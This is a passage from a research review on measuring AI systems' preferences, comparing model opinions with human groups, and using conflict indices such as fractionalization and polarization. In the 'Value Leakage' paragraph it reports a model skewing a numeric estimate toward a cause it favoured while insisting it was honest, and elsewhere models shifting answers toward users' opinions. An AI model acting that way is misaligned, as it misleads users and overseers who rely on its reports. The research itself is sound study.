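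Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest models formed cycles (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in under 1% of sampled triples. Some preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this if asked directly.

These utilities describe outcomes, so an observer still has to convert them into weights for issue areas. One way is to divide the gap between the best and worst outcomes in each area by the largest such gap. If an assistant's utilities differ by 3 between deleting and keeping recordings, and by 0.5 between a warm and a cool room, its weights would be 1 for privacy and 0.17 for heating. But this method gives every system a weight of 1 for some issue, even if all its preferences are weak. The unit of utility is also arbitrary,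 so a difference of 0.5 may not mean the same for the assistant as for Mira. Giving the assistant 100 credits, as in quadratic voting, would produce matching units, but a credit still might not represent the same amount of concern for both.

### Whether the preferences are stable

Forced answers may reflect the question's format rather than any preference. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models chose among four meaningless labels whose order varied. A version of Cohere Command picked the label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable responses, and Grok 3 picked whichever label came first in all 50. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Their fitted utilities predicted other choices better when they treated such cases as 50–50. That supports their reading, but a strong habit of answering "A" could also hide a weak preference.

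Their own checks varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels of the questions, and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The estimated utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes.

Changing the situation has a larger effect. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money, but that hiding the social context shifted their choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that how closely models' choices match their stated values depends heavily on whether the models may answer neutrally or abstain. In some versions of the test, the correlation fell to about zero or below. Forcing a model to choose can therefore make it appear to care about an issue when it is indifferent.

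A model's preferences can also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured preferences from two models' internal activity and reports that harmful tasks ranked below harmless ones, but above them when the model played an evil persona. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes describing a model by several rankings instead of one. If that is right, a single weight for each issue may average rankings that the model never uses together.

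### Whether the preferences predict conduct

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five models ranked 72 entities and then tested the models' behaviour in separate conversations. The rankings closely matched the models' advice on where to donate (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, the entity's rank had a mixed effect on accuracy across models, of under one percentage point. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

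Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested effort more directly. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcomes were at stake.

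| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. The exception is the last row, where entries got worse when winning would fund something harmful.

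One reply is that stated choices are the wrong starting point. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The models tended to avoid longer versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words, more than longer versions of creative ones. More capable models were more coherent when choosing which questions to answer. They were also more coherent when choosing between occupational tasks, but that trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded models with a strong habit of choosing the first or second option. Wang and colleagues answer that inconsistent choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That fairly describes the behaviour, but it doesn't help an observer who needs to know how much a model cares.

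There is also evidence that models' values affect their work without the user's knowledge. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one case, where the estimate had to be below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and lowered it to 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

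These results are fairly consistent with the idea that preferences matter most where a task leaves room for judgment. Users cannot easily check donation advice or rough estimates, whereas training pushes models to do their best on essays and reading questions. Slama and colleagues likewise suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences when a model is helping a user. The money transfers fit this pattern less well.

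An observer should therefore infer an AI system's weights from decisions like those it will make in use. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues) does this by asking a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then finding the weights on each kind of error that best explain its decisions. For example, if a medical model recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease exceeds 10%, it acts as though a missed case were nine times as bad as a needless treatment. For the assistant in the flat, an observer could vary how useful a recording is and how likely it is to leak, and see at what point the assistant deletes it.

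## Comparing AI systems with human groups issue by issue

To score conflict, an observer needs to know what each agent wants and how much it cares about each issue. Surveys are a cheap way to get this information from people, and researchers now put the same questions to language models. Comparing the answers shows the issues on which a model responds much like a particular group, though a survey answer is only indirect evidence of a goal.

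### Choosing questions, groups and a distance

Researchers usually give a model multiple-choice questions that people have already answered. They sort the questions by topic and the people by group, then calculate how far the model's answers are from each group's on each topic. The choice of distance measure alone can determine which of two models looks better aligned.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) created OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 questions, and used it to compare language models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave each answer with the share of people who had chosen that answer. Collina and colleagues later tested their mixes of models on OpinionQA.

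Most of the answers run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that says "not at all", but some common measures of distance would rate the two models the same. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one set of answers into the other, with neighbouring options one step apart. Their score is:

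alignment = average over questions of [1 − W ÷ (N − 1)]

W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1. With four options, the model whose answer is "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and the one whose answer is "not at all" scores 0.

High scores on this scale are less impressive than they look, because a model whose answers are spread evenly over the options, favoring none of them, still scores at least 0.5 on any question with ordered options.

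The score also rewards something other than low conflict. Suppose 70% of a group answers yes to a question and 30% answers no.

| How the model answers | Alignment score | Chance of disagreeing with a random member of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes 70% of the time, no 30% | 1.00 | 42% |
| Always yes | 0.70 | 30% |

Copying the group's split gives a perfect score but more disagreement. This is sensible for a model that simulates the public. But someone who asks an assistant for advice gets a single answer, so the chance of disagreement, which the pairwise conflict model measures, matters more.

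On most topics, the models' answers matched the American public's about as well as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Santurkar and colleagues also found that a model's answers do not align with the same groups on every topic. Even text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model whose answers were generally liberal, gave conservative answers on topics such as religion.

The alignment score weights every question equally, so a topic with many questions counts for more than a topic with few, regardless of which topic people care about more. The voting-advice study by Atkinson and Saproza had importance ratings from each voter, but OpinionQA and the other comparisons in this section have none.

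*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the same score to 144 questions that people in 66 countries and territories had answered for the World Values Survey. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86, but every model's scores differed a lot between countries. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.79 with Egypt.

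Some of these differences arise because some countries are closer to world opinion, and a model with average views would match those countries better. Liu and colleagues therefore used the average of all countries' answers as a benchmark and compared each country's score with the score the benchmark would get. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as the benchmark was. It had also scored well with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the benchmark was closer to all three, so the high scores reflected how typical those countries are. The researchers asked each model to give a percentage for every answer, which may reveal what a model expects people to say more than what it would tell a user.

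### Swiss questionnaires and referendums

The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of distance measure. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested language models on Swiss politics in two ways. One test gave 66 models Smartvote, an online questionnaire of 75 policy questions that helps voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler then compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament.

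The other test used 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models read the official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, so Barmettler left it out of the analysis.

On Smartvote, a yes counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and a no as 0. Agreement between a model and a party is:

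agreement = 100 × [1 − average of (model's answer − politician's answer)² ÷ 100²]

Squaring the differences makes small ones count for little. "Rather yes" and "rather no" fall on opposite sides of a question, but this formula gives them 75% agreement, compared with 50% using the plain difference. Barmettler acknowledges that squaring may slightly favour centrist parties, whose members give moderate answers. Using plain differences hardly changed the rankings of agreement between models and parties.

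All 66 models were left of the parliament's centre on the Smartvote questionnaire. The lean was significant in nine of 13 policy categories, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. On the questionnaire, models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums.

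Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about concrete proposals. That may be right, but Smartvote also contains concrete proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the two tests cover different issues. Putting the same policies to models in both formats would separate the effect of the format from that of the issues.

The models also differed widely in how often they agreed with the voters.

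| Model | Agreement with the result | Share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 45% |
| Command A | 79.2% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 54% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 6% |

These figures imply that voters accepted 22 of the 48 proposals, so a model that always voted no would have agreed with the result 54% of the time. Grok agreed only slightly more often. It voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, which suggests resistance to change more than a political leaning. Grok and Mistral disagreed with voters only by opposing proposals that voters accepted.

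A model can agree with a referendum's result and still disagree with many of the voters. The narrowest winning share was 50.4%, so a model on the winning side of that referendum disagreed with almost half of those who voted. If we treat votes as goals and set all weights to 1, the average conflict between that model and a voter is 0.496.

GPT-5.4 may also have memorised the results, since most of the referendums had probably been in the news before its training ended. Barmettler compared referendums before and after the models' release dates and found no significant drop, but the two models with reported figures, Command A and Llama, had only eight votes each after release. Barmettler argues that memorisation could not explain the shift towards the centre, because a referendum's result does not determine which party a model's answers match. But if centrist parties are usually on the winning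 side, the answers of a model that has memorised the results will match theirs more often.

The models resembled one another more than politicians of the same party did. On Smartvote, two models from different families agreed 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for two politicians in the same party. The formula may account for some of this, because it favours moderate answers. Still, such strong similarity weakens the hope that competition between AI systems will help users, because that hope depends on the systems having different biases.

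A model's answers also sometimes varied with the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. A table of goals would therefore need a separate row for each language.

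### Whose side models take on US regulations

Public comments on regulations can show which issues people raise themselves, which surveys can't do because their questions are fixed in advance. US federal agencies publish proposed rules, invite anyone to comment, and must respond to significant comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and asked five language models for feedback on the proposals in 558 rulemakings.

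They used software to split the comments and the models' feedback into separate claims. Another language model then judged whether a model's claim and a commenter's claim made the same point, made opposing points, or did neither. For each group of commenters:

agreement = same ÷ (same + opposing)

| Source of the claims | Agreement with industry | Agreement with labour unions | Agreement with all commenters |
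|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Other human commenters | 0.77 | Too few pairs | 0.75 |

All five models agreed with industry more than with labour, although GPT-5's 7-point gap could be due to chance. None of the five is a current model. People agreed with one another more often than any model agreed with them, partly because models hedge. When a model took a position on a human claim, it both supported and opposed that claim 18% of the time.

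This ratio describes only a fifth to a third of what the models wrote. More than half of their claims made a new point on a topic that commenters had raised. Three quarters of labour's claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Procedure accounted for 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims and 16% of people's. The topics people choose to write about roughly indicate what they care about, so these figures suggest that models and unions differ in the weights they give to issues as well as in their goals. The ratio does not capture this difference because it leaves out any point that the model never raised.

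The figures depend on how the claims are weighted. Averaged over the five models, agreement was 0.44 with labour and 0.54 with the other groups. When Spangher and colleagues reweighted labour's claims to match the other groups' mix of arguments, agreement with labour rose to 0.49, so about half the gap comes from the kinds of argument that unions make. Counting each human claim once, instead of once for every model claim it matched, raised overall agreement from 0.53 to 0.59.

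The researchers also had the models write as seven kinds of commenter, including a union and a law firm, and weighted them equally. They mention the alternative of weighting each kind by its share of real commenters, which would give individuals about 60% of the total, but did not calculate the result. Playing a role changed which side a model took far more than which points it made. A model writing as a union was hardly more likely to reproduce the claims of real unions than one writing as another kind of commenter.

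Another weighting mistake had made labour look overrepresented. An earlier version of the study divided each group's share of the human claims that models matched by its share of all comments. By this measure, labour appeared two to four times as often as expected. But models write about the same number of claims however many comments a rule attracts, so they match a larger share of the claims on rules with few comments. Most union claims are on those rules. Randomly swapping the group labels within each rulemaking still gave labour 2.75 times its expected share. When the researchers compared each group with others commenting on the same rules, every group was within about 4% of its expected share. However, the models were less likely to agree with labour's points.

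Whether this amounts to a bias against labour depends on how often other people agree with unions. Spangher and colleagues write in their main text that models agree with labour even less than other commenters do, but conclude in their appendix that models are no more opposed to labour than those commenters are. The direct comparison has only six pairs of claims that involve labour. In a larger comparison, using human claims from other rulemakings by the same agency, people agreed with labour 14% of the time and with every other group 23% to 36% of the time. The appendix's conclusion is more convincing, since models seem to side with the typical commenter, who does not share labour's demands.

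The exact levels of agreement are uncertain because judging opposition is difficult. When four other language models reviewed a sample of pairs that the original judge had called opposing, they confirmed only 18% to 33% of them and labelled most of the rest as related. Two other judges reproduced labour's low ranking across all the pairs but did not rank the five models in the same order.

### Groups and topics behind an average

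An average over many judgments gives the most weight to whoever supplied the most judgments. Imai and colleagues, whose own training method lets the strength of preferences vary, tested how this affects small groups. They trained a small Llama model with a standard method and measured how much more likely it was to produce the answer a person preferred than the one they rejected. They compared these margins across education levels in two datasets of human preferences.

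In both collections, education groups with few judgments tended to have smaller margins than the overall average. Suppose one group supplies 90 judgments with an average margin of 0.8 and another supplies 10 with an average of 0.2. The average over judgments is 0.74, which looks satisfactory, while the average over groups is 0.50. Readers can detect a problem from the average over groups, but they still need each group's figure to see who is affected. Those figures can be unreliable, since Imai and colleagues sampled 425 examples from each collection, which leaves few for the smallest groups.

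An average over users can be just as misleading. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 conversations with six AI systems on five topics. In most conversations, a scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned opinion in small talk. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 10. Timoneda recorded refusals separately, including answers that described both sides without endorsing either.

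| System | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Refuses 7%; moves towards the user | Answers most users; moves towards them | Firm for every user |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Refuses 92%; answers mainly strong conservatives | Refuses 96% | Firm for every user |
| Grok 4.3 | Refuses 85%; moves towards conservatives | Leans against independence with every user | Plays down the problem with sceptics |
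| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Refuses 76%; moves towards the user | Answers most users; moves towards them | Firm for every user |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Refuses 78%; moves towards the user | Refuses most users; moves towards the rest | Firm for every user |
| Gemma 4 | Refuses everyone | Refuses nearly everyone | Firm, but often refuses sceptics |

No system behaved the same way on all three topics. All six also condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it, and moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability to adapt.

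Many audits score a refusal as 5, the middle of the scale, so several systems look centrist on abortion for different reasons. Gemma refused everyone, while Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. With refusals scored this way, the average hardly changed between Grok 3 (5.10) and Grok 4.3 (4.72). But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averages on the three questions ranged from 3.9 to 4.7.

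The pairwise conflict model would treat a refusal differently, because an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. Suppose two users hold positions of 10 and 0, and the conflict value is the distance between two positions divided by 10. A system that always answers 5 scores 0.5. A system that refuses both users scores 0 if refusing means having no goal, and 0.5 if a refusal counts as the midpoint. A system that tells each user what they believe also scores 0, although it gives them opposite answers. Those answers are little evidence of what the system would do if it had to act on the issue, and the research on models' inferred utilities suggests that stated choices predict some kinds of conduct much better than others.

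The distance between two people's answers is also a poor measure of how incompatible their goals are. Two people at opposite ends of the pineapple scale are 10 points apart, as are two people at opposite ends of the Catalan scale. The first two can order separate pizzas, but Catalonia cannot be both independent and part of Spain. A conflict value should therefore be close to 0 for the pizza and close to 1 for Catalonia. An observer can determine this only by asking what would have to happen for each person to be satisfied.

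Most of the systems refused so often on abortion that there is little evidence about their answers. Claude, for example, took a position only 65 times in the conversations with an assigned opinion. If the refusals hid the least favourable possible answers, only GPT-5.5's tendency to move towards the user on abortion would be certain to remain. The two judges were also among the systems tested, but the main results held with either judge alone.

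### What an ideology score leaves out

Political scientists have argued for longer about replacing many issues with one number. An ideology score combines a person's answers on many issues to place them on a line from liberal to conservative. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) argues that these scores measure consistency, meaning how often a citizen's preferred policies are liberal or conservative, and that researchers misread them as summaries of what citizens want. Once researchers account for this difference, legislators appear about as moderate as citizens, contrary to the common belief that they are more extreme.

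An AI system can have the same ideology score as a voter and still disagree with that voter on every issue. For example, one voter might want a compromise on each of ten issues, while another wants strongly liberal policies on five and strongly conservative policies on the other five. Both can score in the middle of the scale. An AI system that favoured compromise on everything would then have the same score as both voters, but it would agree completely with the first and be half the scale away from the second on every issue.

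In a 2023 article called "Moderates", Fowler and colleagues argued instead that most people whose answers seem to mix left and right hold genuinely centrist views. They also argued that these people matter a great deal in elections because they are more likely to change their vote in response to a candidate's ideology and quality. Their method compares rival explanations of people's survey answers and sorts respondents by the explanation that fits. It classifies respondents as moderates if their answers fit a liberal–conservative scale and their estimated position is near the middle.

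Broockman and a co-author object that the article infers centrist views on single issues from this position without measuring whether people support centrist policies. The data come from two-option questions, which can't show whether a person who supports a higher minimum wage and opposes stricter gun laws wants small changes or sweeping ones. Sorting respondents is a fair way to test which explanation fits the pattern of answers, but it can't replace asking people to choose from a range of policies. In Broockman's earlier research, people seldom chose the centrist ones.

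The dispute affects claims that a model is centrist or extreme. Suppose 60% of citizens take the liberal side on each of ten issues, so the average citizen is liberal on six. A model that always sided with the majority would be liberal on all ten and look far more extreme than the public, but it would disagree with a random citizen 40% of the time, the lowest possible rate. A model that was liberal on six issues and conservative on four would match the average citizen's ideology score but disagree with a random citizen 48% of the time.

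## Tests against real disagreements and conflicts among people

A score can accurately describe what people want and still poorly predict whether they fight about it. Kierans and colleagues tested their model on simulated populations and two worked cases, not on real disputes. But researchers have compared two measures closely related to the area score with real events. These are contention, which the model is based on, and fractionalization, an index that economists and political scientists use in research on civil war.

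### Contention in polls and votes

Jang and colleagues kept contention and importance as two dimensions because the Brexit referendum and the photograph of the dress had similar contention but very different consequences. On their rescaled measure, the referendum had the maximum contention of 1.00. A BuzzFeed poll about the dress, with 3.5 million responses split about two to one, scored 0.88. After the referendum, world stock markets had their worst one-day fall up to that time and the prime minister resigned, whereas nearly everyone soon forgot the dress.

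More examples came from iSideWith, a website where people answer policy questions and rate the importance of each issue. In an earlier paper, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues placed 52 of its questions on the two dimensions. Gun control and abortion were high on both. Users were just as divided over incentives for trucks to run on alternative fuels, but rated the issue as unimportant. They rated preserving the national parks as fairly important and mostly agreed about it (0.26). These placements are plausible but only illustrate the dimensions. A test would need to compare the scores with some later outcome, such as protests or lobbying.

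Contention also depends heavily on the population. In Pew Research Center surveys, 98% of members of a large American scientific association said that humans had evolved over time, while 31% of US adults said that humans had always existed in their present form. If nearly everyone answered, contention over evolution is below 0.1 among the scientists and above 0.8 among the public.

How one counts people who take no side matters just as much. For the 2016 US presidential election, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated a contention of 0.89 among voters. The two main candidates' votes alone would give almost exactly 1, so this figure seems to treat third-party voters as having no stance. When they added the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote, contention fell to 0.31. That is lower than the 0.39 for whether gun buyers should have to pass a background check, one of the two least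 contentious questions on iSideWith. The populations differ, since the iSideWith figures cover only people who chose to use the site. Still, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues call the election extremely divisive, and a contention of 0.31 does not reflect that. The pairwise conflict model has the same weakness, because it also counts agents without a goal in the denominator.

The choice of which stances to include can also reverse a comparison. Utah had nearly the lowest contention of any state when only votes for Trump and Clinton were counted. It had the highest when third-party candidates were included, because one of them won 21.3% of the vote there.

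### Attention on Twitter

Jang and colleagues identified Twitter users' stances from hashtags such as #voteleave and #strongerin. They measured a topic's importance as the share of each day's users who discussed it, and multiplied this by contention. For the US election, the product peaked on the days of the presidential debates, after the release of a damaging recording of Trump, and on election day. It was highest on election day.

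The peaks match real events, but they mostly reflect how many people were talking. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found that contention among tweets that took a side was high throughout, so the score rose on debate days because more people joined in, not because the two sides became more evenly matched.

Attention is also a doubtful stand-in for importance. Jang and colleagues' collection averaged about 60,000 tweets a day about the dress and 174,000 about Brexit. In the earlier paper, which used different samples, the dress had about three times as many tweets a day as Brexit. Neither ratio resembles the difference in consequences that led the researchers to add importance to their measure. Asking people how much they care, as iSideWith did, avoids this problem, although people can exaggerate.

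### Finding controversial Wikipedia articles

Only the Wikipedia test used the scores to make predictions. Jang and colleagues ranked articles by how controversial the scores predicted they would be, then compared the rankings with 1,551 articles that Wikipedia's own list or earlier human judges had marked as controversial. They estimated contention from conflict between pairs of an article's editors, and measured importance as the share of all Wikipedia editors who had changed the article. They used M, an existing score from research on "edit wars", for comparison.

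They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen controversial article ranks above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

| Score | Alone | Multiplied by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Contention | 0.649 | 0.660 |
| M | 0.649 | 0.630 |

Contention alone did as well as M, which is a respectable result for a general model of disagreement, but adding importance improved it only slightly. Out of 1,000 random pairs of articles, contention puts 649 in the right order, and multiplying it by importance adds 11 more. Multiplying M by importance instead reduced the number of correctly ordered pairs by 19. If importance were basic to controversy, it should probably help both scores, or at least harm neither. Jang and colleagues give no margin of error, so the gain could also be due to chance.

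The label "controversial" is a weak test. Wikipedia's editors compiled the list, and they may be more likely to notice disputes on articles with many editors. A score that rises with the number of editors could then predict the label better without measuring importance to anyone. The test also used one importance figure for each article, so it provides no evidence about giving each agent its own weight.

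### The area score as fractionalization

Research on civil war offers a harder test, because the outcome is deaths. It applies to the area score because the two fields arrived at the same formula. With ethnic groups in place of groups of agents who share a goal, the area score for a large population with mutually exclusive goals and weights of 1 becomes:

fractionalization = 1 − Σ nᵢ²

Here nᵢ is group i's share of the population, and the index is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups. The index goes back to a 1964 Soviet atlas of the world's peoples, according to *Ethnicity and Conflict: Theory and Facts*, a 2012 review by Joan Esteban, Laura Mayoral and Debraj Ray.

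Fractionalization treats any two groups as equally different. The linguist Joseph Greenberg's work in 1956 led to a version that allows for degrees of difference:

distance-weighted fractionalization = Σ nᵢ × nⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summing over all i and j

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j. The formula gives the average distance between two people drawn at random, which Rao used to compare populations. If the distances are conflict values, the formula gives the area score with graded conflict. It can also include weights if everyone in a group has the same weight, in which case the distance becomes the conflict value multiplied by the geometric mean of the two groups' weights.

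### Why two large camps can be worse than ten small ones

Fractionalization rises as a population splits into more groups. That may be the wrong direction for predicting conflict, since a society of many small groups may have none that is strong enough to fight. In 1994, Esteban and Ray proposed a measure of polarization based on two ideas. People feel alienated from groups that are distant from their own, and they identify more strongly with their own group when it is large. The version that researchers later applied to civil conflict is:

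polarization = Σ nᵢ² × nⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summing over all i and j

This formula differs from distance-weighted fractionalization only in squaring the first group's share. One factor of nᵢ counts the people in the group, and the other represents how strongly each of them identifies with it. In the general formula, the exponent on this second factor can vary. The version above uses an exponent of 1. An exponent of 0 removes identification and gives distance-weighted fractionalization.

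When all distances are 1, polarization is the chance that, of three people drawn at random, the first two belong to the same group and the third to another. This chance is small when every group is small, because the first two people rarely belong to the same group.

For k equal groups, fractionalization is (k − 1)/k and polarization is (k − 1)/k². The last column shows contention divided by its maximum for k stances, as Jang and colleagues rescaled it.

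| Number of equal groups | Fractionalization | Polarization | Rescaled contention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1 |

Ten camps are therefore much worse than two by fractionalization, much better by polarization, and no different by rescaled contention. Kierans and colleagues found it intuitive that more goals should mean more misalignment, but whether they do depends on what one expects misalignment to lead to.

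When there are only two groups and the distance between them is 1, polarization is always half of fractionalization, whether the split is 50–50 or 90–10. The choice of index therefore hardly matters for a set of yes-or-no questions, because both indices rank them in the same order.

### What the winners get

Esteban and Ray later argued that both indices can predict conflict, depending on what the groups are fighting over. A *public* prize, such as political power or the dominance of a religion, benefits each member of the winning group in full, however large the group is. The winners of a *private* prize, such as oil revenue, divide it among themselves.

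In their model, each group spends time, effort and money on the conflict, and its chance of winning equals its share of everything spent. For large populations, the result is approximately:

cost of conflict ÷ value of the prizes = α × [λ × polarization + (1 − λ) × fractionalization]

The cost and the prizes are amounts per person. λ is the share of the prizes' value that is public, and α is group cohesion, meaning how much people care about the rest of their group when deciding what to contribute.

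Polarization matters for public prizes because group size counts twice. A larger group has more people who benefit if it wins, and more people who take that shared benefit into account. Distance also matters because the losers have to live under the winner's policies and would rather lose to a group that wants something similar. With a private prize, a larger group means a smaller share for each member, and the losers get nothing whoever wins, so neither group identity nor distance matters.

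With full cohesion (α = 1), two equal groups at a distance of 1 would spend 25% of the prizes' value fighting over a purely public prize, and ten would spend 9%. For a purely private prize, the figures are 50% and 90%. Ten groups would spend more than two when the public share is below about 71%, and less when it is above that.

The formula also supports multiplying disagreement by importance in the pairwise conflict model, because the total spent on conflict is proportional to the value of the prizes. But Esteban and Ray's model uses the same values for everyone, so it doesn't show how to combine the weights of two agents who care to different degrees.

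### Ethnic divisions and civil conflict

Earlier studies had found little or no link between ethnic fractionalization and civil war. In 2005, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that civil war was linked to a simplified index of polarization but not to fractionalization. *Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) then tested the two indices together, along with distance-weighted fractionalization.

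They studied 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 in five-year periods, for a total of 1,125 observations. They counted a period as one of conflict if fighting between the government and an internal opponent killed at least 25 people in any one of its years. They took the groups from a list of more than 800 ethnic and ethnoreligious groups compiled by the political scientist James Fearon, and measured the distance between groups by how far apart their languages are on the family tree of languages. Their statistical model of the probability of conflict also accounted for population, income, oil and diamonds, mountainous land, territory cut off from the rest of the country, democracy, and conflict in the previous period.

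Both indices predicted conflict. The first three rows of the table show how the estimated probability changes when a country moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile of an index while everything else stays at its average.

| Test | Polarization | Fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25 deaths in a year | 13% to 29% | 12% to 25% |
| The same, with at least 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict | 7% to 17% | 7% to 16% |
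| At least 1,000 deaths in a year | Under 3% to just under 10% | 3% to 6% |
| Groups defined by language alone | Significant | Not significant |
| Outbreak of a new conflict after at least five years without one | Significant | Not significant |

Polarization was significant in every test, including when the researchers left out Africa, Asia and Latin America one at a time. Fractionalization, the index that matches the area score, was significant in the main test but not in several others.

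Distance-weighted fractionalization had a negative coefficient. Following the theory, Esteban and colleagues divided this index by the country's population and included it alongside the other two indices, so the coefficient doesn't show how well the index would predict conflict alone, or that a higher graded area score means less conflict. They interpret the negative sign as evidence that groups in open conflict are highly cohesive.

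To test the role of the prize, they needed an estimate of how public it was in each country. They reasoned that there is more to gain from controlling a state whose rulers face few limits, and more private wealth to seize where there is oil. Their estimate was:

public share = (power × income) ÷ (power × income + oil reserves)

Income and oil reserves are measured per person. Power is an index based on autocracy, weak checks on the executive, and violations of political rights and civil liberties. As the theory predicts, polarization was more strongly linked to conflict where the prize was more public, and fractionalization where it was more private. Once the researchers included these combinations, neither polarization nor fractionalization had a significant effect of its own. The pattern was the same when they added a measure of group cohesion from the World Values Survey, although the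 data covered only 53 countries.

Esteban and colleagues infer that ethnic groups fight mainly over power and money, and that ancient hatreds matter little. This inference goes further than the evidence, because an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. Their category of public prizes also includes the satisfaction of avenging past defeats, which is hard to separate from hatred.

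### How much weight the civil-conflict results can bear

The results depend on how people are grouped. For Mexico, Fearon's list has four groups, while the language database Ethnologue has 291 living languages. With Fearon's groups, the simplified polarization index, which sets every distance between groups to 1, predicted conflict about as well as the full index. With language groups, only the full index predicted conflict. Including distances makes a measure less sensitive to fine divisions, since splitting a group into two very similar ones adds little. This is a good reason to use graded conflict values in the pairwise conflict model too, where an observer might otherwise count two slightly different goals as completely opposed.

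The distances are only rough substitutes for conflicting wishes. Spanish and Catalan share seven branches out of a possible 15 on the language tree, and the study's formula gives them a distance of about 0.04. Spanish and Basque share none, so their distance is 1. But supporters and opponents of Catalan independence want incompatible things, however similar their languages are. Esteban and colleagues chose language because conflict is unlikely to have changed it, whereas fighting may make groups' survey answers more hostile. Because of this choice, the study measures divisions between groups rather than between goals.

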